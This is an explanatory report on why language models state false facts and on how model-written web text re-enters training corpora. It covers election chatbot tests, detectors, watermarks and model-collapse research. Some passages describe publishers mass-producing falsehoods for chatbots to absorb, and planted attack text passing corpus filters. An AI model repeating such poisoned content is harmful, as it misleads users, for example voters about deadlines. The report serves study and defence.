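# Correcting language models' errors about the world when their training text includes model output

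## What a language model learns from, and what counts as an error about the world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Developers train the models mostly on text, including books, scientific papers, forum threads, computer code and a great many web pages. People then ask them about things outside that text, such as when the polls close or what causes a disease, and some of the answers are false. A false statement about anything outside the model's text is an external-world error. Its effects can outlast the conversation, because language models now write a growing share of new web text, and developers train later models on the web.

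### Pretraining and its loss

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, the training corpus. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "DEEPSEEK", for example, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows in the corpus.

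The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text from the training distribution $p$, $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that text, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. With natural logarithms, the loss on that token is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.61 at 0.01.

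Suppose a corpus mentions the opening year of a bridge ten times. Nine mentions give 1931, copied from a faulty guidebook, and one gives 1932, which is correct. If each year is one token and the surrounding words offer no clue to which one follows, a model that puts 0.9 on 1931 and 0.1 on 1932 has the lowest possible average loss over the ten mentions, 0.33. A model with the probabilities swapped would put 0.9 on the correct year, but its loss would be 2.08. Pretraining would push that model towards the guidebook's mistake, because the loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, not on when the bridge opened.

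Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a prompt about the first person to walk on the Moon. The user is in effect asking which words most probably follow that prompt in the vast public body of text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply. "The Shire" is an equally good reply to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The model does the same calculation in both cases, although only the Armstrong answer concerns the real world. Shanahan wrote that the model by itself has "no access to any external reality against which its words might be ...".

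A pretrained model does contain some information about the world. Most people who write about the Moon landing name the right astronaut, so a model that matches their text also learns the fact. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Keyon Vafa and coworkers trained a language model on records of New York taxi journeys. The model learned enough about the city to produce usable routes for ordinary journeys, and the researchers could draw a street map of Manhattan from its internal state. But the map included flyovers and connecting streets that do not exist, and the model gave impossible routes when a prompt mentioned closures and diversions.

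### Post-training and use

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into something like an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on ratings by people or other models, or on automatic checks, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. At this stage, information from outside the corpus can affect what the model learns about a fact. For example, a rater who knows that the bridge opened in 1932 can mark down an answer of 1931. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

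They also argue that it can entrench another sort of error. They examined ten well-known benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model for high marks also encourage it to guess.

In daily use, the model is usually part of a larger system. Many systems use retrieval, in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to read. Others let the model call tools such as a calculator or a program. Shanahan insists on distinguishing the model from the system, and this matters for correction because a system can fetch a page published this morning even if the model's parameters are a year old. But retrieval can also fetch the wrong document. According to Communications of the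 ACM, the software represents texts as points in a space with very many dimensions, and when several items lie close together, it is not guaranteed to extract the right one. For instance, a page about the registration deadline for the last election could lie very near a page about the deadline for this one.

### Three kinds of external-world error

Language models learn some falsehoods from their training text. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", the name of a technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025) traced its spread through research papers and reported software engineer Alexander Magazinov's guess that it came from faulty digital processing of a two-column article from 1959. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, also cites a later mistranslation between Farsi and English, and notes that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may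 reproduce the phrase. The phrase probably reached the models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, called it a "digital fossil".

Language models also make errors by inventing details they have not learned. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. A model can make this kind of error without having been trained on a false web page. In ordinary text a date nearly always follows "was born on", so a model that matches the text well puts nearly all its probability on dates, and for any one person 364 of those are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a related theorem about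 arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. Roughly, if a pretrained model's probabilities fit the text, its error rate on such facts will be at least the fraction of them that appear only once in the corpus. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes a corpus with no false statements, so cleaning the corpus cannot remove errors of this kind. The result also applies only to pretrained models. As the paper points out, a system could avoid inventing anything by looking up answers in a fixed list and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

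A stale answer used to be true but is now false. In October 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that, for an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode gave the wrong congressional district and said that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The answer about Hoyer would be wrong even if every page about him in the corpus had been accurate when it was written.

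Readers often can't tell from the answer alone which kind of error has occurred. In the same test, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. It may have invented the race, copied a faulty web page, or repeated information from 2024, when Missouri did elect a senator. The distinction still matters because a fix for one kind of error may not work for the others.

### How often current systems are wrong

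The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several large tests. In one, the firm Dewey Digital put common voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate was one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

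In the Washington Post's test, 22% of the voter guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the reporters, Schaul and Duncan, that it had taken steps to strengthen its safeguards. It had recently announced a partnership with Democracy Works to bring official voting information into Claude. OpenAI, which has also announced a partnership with Democracy Works, said it fixes problems when it learns of them. The reporters observed that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data sources.

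The 13.9% figure from Innovating for the Public Good combines outdated answers with otherwise inaccurate ones. An earlier test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), separates them. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, 6% were inaccurate in some other way, and 16% were right at the core but unclear or missing something a voter would need. Outdated answers therefore made up about half of the outright errors, even though every model had web search switched on. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave information from past elections in 20% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete in 89%. These error rates are probably higher than voters meet nationwide, because the researchers chose states partly for recent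 rule changes and litigation. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may not have the election safeguards of the consumer products.

Voting rules are a hard case because they are local and change often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a broader benchmark that tests factual recall in fields including law, health, business and the sciences. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, on a question set from which the company has removed the questions that had become too easy.

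The same model answers 79% of the questions correctly. The gap between 79 and 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves roughly 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So when Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The company calls this measure the hallucination rate, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does best on it, at 4%. But a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, so the rate is of little use without the model's accuracy. The Washington Post found the same trade-off. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong congressional district least often because they usually didn't name one.

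### Where a correction can enter

Somebody who wants to put an external-world error right can act at four points.

Developers can correct errors earliest in the corpus, by deleting false text before training or giving it less weight. This is difficult even for a single nonsense phrase. In The Conversation, Snoswell and colleagues noted that a keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove legitimate mentions, including their own article. Outsiders can seldom help, because OpenAI and many other developers do not disclose precisely what they train on. A cleaner corpus improves only the models trained on it afterwards.

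Developers can instead change what either stage of training rewards. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and penalise mistakes accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A model tuned to such tests should invent less. It would also leave more questions unanswered, including some it would have got right, and it would still repeat a falsehood from its training text if it assigned that falsehood a high probability.

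A third possibility is to change a finished model, by training it further on the corrected fact or by editing its parameters directly. This avoids the expense of a new pretraining run, but it can have side effects. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which training on new information at first made models invent things less often, and later more often.

The last chance to correct an error is when the system answers a question. Retrieval is the obvious remedy for stale answers, but it doesn't change the model, so the correction is only as good as the document the system fetches. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The site's owner, who described himself to Schaul and Duncan as "just a guy with a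 laptop", has since fixed the page. After the same test, Amazon paused the ability of its assistant, Alexa, to make voter guides.

The practical question is therefore which external-world errors anyone can correct, by what means, at what financial cost, and with how many unanswered questions and new mistakes. The Burke County case shows why the answer may change over time. A person noticed that error because two reporters telephoned or wrote to him about it. If nobody had contacted him, the page would have stayed on the web, and the next developer to collect a training corpus could have picked it up.

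## How model-written text enters later training data

Text passes from one model to another most simply when somebody publishes model-written text and a program copies it, as happened with the website that misled ChatGPT about Burke County. In other cases, the text first goes through a person, a translator or a developer, and is harder to recognise as model-written.

### Routes from one model to the next

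Most websites that consist largely of model-written text exist to make money. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of them, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The largest group that the paper traced to a single advertising account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Some publishers take over an address with a respectable past, which would mislead software that trusts pages based on the age of their address. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

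People also pass on model-written text under their own names. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a survey from early 2024 in which 9% of researchers said they frequently used language models to draft, summarise or restyle text. A year earlier, *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) warned that paid crowdworkers were using models to produce text that their clients had ordered as human work. A writer may also take a false date from a chatbot and put it into an article in their own words. Fresh data is text in which people report what they found out about the world for themselves, so the date is not fresh data even though a person wrote the article.

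Machine translation matters most in languages with little text online. Much of the web in those languages is machine-translated, according to research that He and Govindan cite. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, deleted almost all of it because people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine translations. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia may be one of the largest bodies of text available in a small language, so developers train translation software on it, and the software can repeat Wikipedia's mistakes in later translations.

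Developers also generate training text on purpose. By 2023 they were using ChatGPT's answers in post-training to make smaller models imitate it. For pretraining, they can ask a model to rewrite ordinary web pages in another form, such as a tutorial. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of doing this, and just one of its combinations of instruction and model produced more than 10.5 million documents. A faithful rewrite keeps the original page's claims, so it would also keep a wrong date.

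Finally, some publishers put out falsehoods in bulk in the hope that models will pick them up. Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found a rate of about 5% using different questions. The researchers thought chatbots mostly cited the network when few reliable sources had covered the subject. Chatbots' answers can draw on pages fetched when the question is asked, so neither test shows how much of the material models picked up in training.

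### How much of the web models now write

Estimates run from a tenth of web pages to half of new articles, largely because researchers have counted different things.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Both teams measured what is online at a given moment, including pages many years old. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material, using the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, used a narrower sample in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, selecting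 only English articles and lists with a publication date (55,400 in total) and leaving out pages such as shops and home pages. He and Govindan classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each.

| Study | What it counted | Share generated or edited by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% (33% of English-only pages) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
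| He and Govindan | English sites archived January to July 2026 | 20.9% mostly model-written |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% mostly model-written |

The age of the pages explains much of the spread. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their figure for July 2026 rose from 10% to 35%. But according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, and those pages are not a random sample. The 35% therefore applies only to the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release.

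Age cannot explain the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages of all ages, since both teams sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026. They even used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. In its simplest form the correction is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

where $q$ is the share of pages flagged, $f$ is the share of human-written pages that the detector flags wrongly, $s$ is the share of model-written pages that it catches, and $p$ is the true share of model-written pages. The detector flagged about 1% of Bestvater and colleagues' pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably human-written. In Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks it caught about 72% of fully model-written English text. With those values, 10% becomes only about 13%.

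The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams prepared the pages and set the detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removed many menus and login screens. They also used a more sensitive detector setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Their model includes a second detector, Binoculars, but it did barely better than chance on web pages, so the 33% estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram. For English pages of all ages, a range from a tenth to a third is safer than either figure alone.

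The two teams agree more closely on where the text appears. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on around 10% of .com pages in 2026 and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues put the shares at 29.5% for .com and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. They also ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. Model-generated or model-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, compared with 11.6% in the best connected.

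It is less clear whether the growth has slowed. Graphite's estimate of the model-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The share among all pages should still rise for a while as new articles are added, but more slowly as it approaches 50%. Visokay and colleagues found that the rise sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since. Perhaps other kinds of page are catching up with articles. Established sites are changing too. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites, and on 14% of them the later prose looked markedly more like a model's. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change.

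More model-written text may not mean more false text, but the evidence for this is weak. Dolezal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract factual claims from new websites and paid 50 people to check them. Across 33 months, the share of claims that the checkers refuted did not rise with the share of model-written text (the correlation was −0.19, which is not statistically significant). However, each checker assessed claims from only five articles, so the result rests on at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. With 33 monthly points, only a correlation above roughly 0.34 would have been significant. Monthly averages also cannot show whether model-written pages were less accurate than human-written ones from the same month.

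### From the web to a training corpus

These percentages don't measure the share of model-written text in a training corpus, because developers choose which snapshots to use, delete pages that fail quality rules, remove duplicates and add other sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. OpenAI took Common Crawl data from 2016 to 2019, kept pages that resembled a set of high-quality texts, and removed near-duplicates, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It then added curated sources, and the filtered crawl made up 60% of the training mix.

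Since many developers no longer disclose this much, outsiders have to study open corpora instead. One is FineWeb, built from Common Crawl snapshots up to June 2025. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used it to trace pages made with Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. The program that generates the nonsense is much simpler than a language model, and one page included the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". Two of FineWeb's source snapshots contained 36 such pages, one of which reached the finished corpus. This is consistent with the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which let through 3.0% of the maze pages.

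Filters that stop most gibberish are much less effective against fluent prose. He and Govindan applied the quality rules of Dolma, another open corpus, to pages from Common Crawl. The rules reject text with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. They accepted about 85% of the English pages that were long enough to test. The researchers looked for model-written sites only among the accepted pages, so every site in their 20.9% had at least 15 pages that a real training filter would have accepted. Similarly, *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that examples of deliberately planted text from published attacks passed the filters about as often as clean text did. It recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from, because a filter for surface quality checks neither.

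The share of model-written text in a given corpus tends to be lower than on the web if the developer uses many older snapshots or gives extra weight to universities and other well-connected sites. It tends to be higher if the filters delete more human-written clutter than model-written prose, or if the developer adds pages rewritten by a model.

### How "vegetative electron microscopy" spread

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a rare case where outsiders have reconstructed most of its route from a faulty document to a model, though some steps are guesses.

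Snoswell and colleagues trace the suspected digitization error to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, where "vegetative" is in one column and "electron" is in the next. Papers by Iranian scientists from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. Mistranslation is the likelier cause in those papers, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Retraction Watch reported a correction that supports this explanation, in which the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in another paper that contained the phrase. If a translator produced the phrase independently, the old scans may not have contributed to its use in the Iranian papers.

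A Russian chemist publicly flagged the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in November 2022, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. Springer Nature retracted one of them. Elsevier at first defended another, saying the phrase was short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, though the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

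Snoswell and colleagues gave each model passages from the original papers, stopping just before the phrase, and looked at how it continued. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers inferred the role of Common Crawl by comparing what is known of the models' training data. GPT-3's Common Crawl data covers the years of both Iranian papers, which is consistent with that inference. But nobody has shown which page GPT-3 learned the phrase from, and it could have been one of the scans.

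The last link, from models back to scientific papers, is also an inference. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as more people began writing with models. Some authors may have got the phrase from a model, but others could have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation error. A reader of Retraction Watch pointed to an example from 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. Its results would be harder to interpret now, because newer corpora probably include articles that expose the phrase as nonsense. A model could continue a passage from an old paper with "vegetative electron microscopy" and still explain that no such technique exists when asked. It could also have learned the phrase from text that another model generated for training. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Freethink's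 *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, expects such problems to grow as training data includes more model-written text.

### Detecting and removing model-written text

Developers can try to filter model-written text out of a corpus by its wording. Some classifiers, such as Pangram, are trained on examples labelled as human or machine. Binoculars instead measures how well one language model predicts a text, relative to how well a second, closely related model predicts the first model's guesses. Text that is unusually predictable by this measure probably came from a machine.

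Detectors' error rates depend heavily on the text. Graphite tested three commercial detectors on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and on average each missed less than 2%. They wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. Open detectors do worse. He and Govindan's system, built on Binoculars, mislabels only 0.12% of human-written sites, but it missed every test site that they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, so their 20.9% is a lower bound. In Visokay and colleagues' study, Open Pangram caught only 36% of model-written text in languages other than English. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, and a developer who deleted every flagged page would lose that human writing. Detectors also lose accuracy when a person edits the text or another model rewrites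 it, as *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) points out.

Cost is another obstacle. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages that He and Govindan tested, but they calculated that checking 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. At Pangram's price, checking the 443 million FineWeb documents from just two snapshots would cost roughly $30 million.

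A watermark, added as the model produces text, makes that text easier to detect. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them, the favoured half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is below one in 10,000. This works only for models whose developers apply a watermark and let others test for it, and a thorough rewrite removes the signal. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easily circumvented and doubt that laws relying on them will be adequate.

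A simpler method is to use only text from before a certain date. Common Crawl records when it captured each page, and a snapshot from 2021 contains almost no model-written text. Visokay and colleagues relied on this to measure false alarms. Talkie-1930, a language model trained on text up to 1930, is an extreme case. *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) describes it as a tool for historians. A strict cut-off would make more of a general assistant's answers out of date, because it would exclude every later discovery, election and change in the law.

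Instead of judging pages one at a time, a developer could test a whole corpus. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, calculate three statistics for this purpose: the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and the extent to which three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Model-written text should score lower on all three. The method then measures how far the corpus lies from human text of the same kind:

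$$s(C) = \sqrt{(f(C)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(C)-\mu)}$$

$f(C)$ holds the three statistics for corpus $C$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance in human text. A corpus counts as suspect if its score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the actual false alarm rate ranged from 4.4% to 6.7% across six kinds of text, including news and legal contracts.

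So far this demonstration is very small. Most of the supposedly human samples came from templates, and in one test vocabulary variety alone ranked the corpora better than the full score did. Myakala and colleagues also mixed eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% machine-like filler and trained a small model on it. The model learned all eight facts. When the researchers removed the most suspicious three-quarters of the collection, they also deleted some of the facts, and the model recalled only six.

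Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not separate true text from false. It would discard a correct page written by a model and keep a chatbot's mistake that a person had retold in their own words. Excluding text published after 2021 would still leave the Iranian papers and the 1950s scans in the corpus. In the earlier bridge example, if people had typed all nine copies of the guidebook's mistake, the detector would remove none of them, and the model would still learn the wrong year, 1931.

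## What is lost when models are trained on model output

In the bridge example, one mention in ten gives the correct opening year, 1932. If the next model learned only from this model's output, that year could also disappear by accident, because a rare statement may not come up in the limited amount of text a model writes. Such losses can add up over a lineage, a sequence of models in which each learns partly from the output of the one before. The resulting decline in quality or variety is usually called model collapse. Researchers define it in several ways, and few of the definitions depend much on whether a model is right about the world.

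### How rare statements disappear

Suppose a statement makes up a fraction $p$ of the statements a model writes, and a developer collects $n$ of them independently. The probability that the collection does not include it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

With $p$ = 1/10,000 and $n$ = 10,000, the statement appears once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never appears. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on this collection has no example of the statement to learn from, and neither does any later model in the lineage. A later model might still print the right year occasionally, because language models give at least a little probability to almost every token. But it would be one guess among many, and nothing in the training data would mark it as correct.

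Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long words survive if each generation of models trains only on a fixed amount of the previous generation's output. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original corpus has at least a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. With ten occurrences the chance is at least 82%, and with a hundred it is practically 100%. Frequently mentioned facts, such as the Moon landing, would therefore take a very long time to disappear. Facts that appear only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, are most at risk. By Kalai and colleagues' theorem, these facts also make errors hard to avoid in the first generation.

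*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple next-token predictor that learns its probabilities by counting. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the lineage always ends up giving a single token all the probability. A token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. With ten mentions of the bridge per generation, the lineage would settle on 1931 with a probability of 90% and on 1932 with a probability of 10%. The paper's bounds put the average time to settle between 4 and 17 generations. The process tends to keep whatever was common at the start, whether true or false, so well-known truths are likely to survive, but a rare correction to a popular mistake is likely to be lost.

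Larger samples reduce this kind of loss. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish it from two errors that can remain even with unlimited data. One occurs when the model cannot represent the shape of the data, as when a model limited to a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. The other comes from the training procedure, which may fail to produce the best available model.

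A developer can also lose rare statements through the choice of temperature, which controls how heavily sampling is weighted toward the most likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The share of 1932 in the model's output would then fall from 10% to 1.2% in one generation and to about 0.015% in the next, regardless of sample size. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that at a low temperature, successive models end up producing only a few outputs. At a high temperature, the information in the original data also disappears.

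### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the original text. This output became the training text for the next generation, and they repeated the process for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

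Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. On real wikitext-2 text, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before extra training and 34 after it.

In the first condition, later generations trained on no original text. The paper describes the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most likely means a rise of 20 to 28 points, since the starting score was 34 and the paper's chart runs to 60. In the second condition, the researchers added a random 10% of the original text at every generation and found only minor degradation, with a chart that stops at 42. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

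The paper's best-known example starts from a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The paper tested whether repetition was the cause by penalising repeated phrases, but this made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

The experiment is weak evidence about how developers' own models will fare. The models were tiny and generated text with beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable continuations at each step and so discards more unusual wording than random sampling would. The first condition also assumes that developers delete all earlier text whenever they train a new model.

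### Adding model output to the old text

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), challenged that last assumption. The researchers pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. The researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones in one version of the experiment, and added the new stories to all the earlier ones in the other.

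When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. At a temperature of 0.3, it reached 9.85. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly lower than at the start. The growing training set could have explained this, so the researchers also tried an equally large set written entirely by the latest model. The loss still rose to 2.18.

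They explained the difference with linear regression, in which a program estimates $d$ unknown weights from $T$ examples whose labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each fitted model labels the next $T$ examples, and the labels again contain noise. If each batch replaces the one before, the expected error in generation $n$ is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

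If the batches accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

In generation $i$, the newest batch is only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise moves the weights $1/i$ as far as the first batch's noise did and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The total over any number of generations stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first batch's contribution.

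The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's. The last row, for comparison, assumes that every added example is real and that $T$ is much larger than $d$.

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output, growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
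| Growing amount of real data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but in this calculation the error is still about 55% higher after ten generations, when the training set is ten times larger. The same amount of real data would have cut the error by roughly 90%.

The language experiment also provides little evidence about facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even its "real" data, TinyStories, and a story about a crab looking for a shell contains few claims that could be false. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation kept the main features, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear. A rare fact could similarly disappear from a model's answers while the average error stayed low.

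### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a larger training set still improves a model if a fixed share of it is synthetic, meaning that it comes from a source that differs from the real data. They also began with linear regression. When there are many examples per weight, the error is roughly

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\,c^2$$

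Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $p_2$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples is from the true rule. Collecting more data shrinks only the first term, so the error can never fall below $p_2^2c^2$.

The paper is right that a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse in this sense, but the floor may be very low. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which starts to dominate at around 100 examples per weight. A 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, which does so only at around 10,000.

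The result mainly assumes that the synthetic share does not shrink as the training set grows, and that the synthetic examples keep the same error even if the models that produce them improve. If the synthetic examples follow the true rule, $c^2$ is zero and the floor disappears. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered a developer who can tell real data from synthetic data and weight them differently. With plenty of real data, the best weight for the synthetic examples is close to zero.

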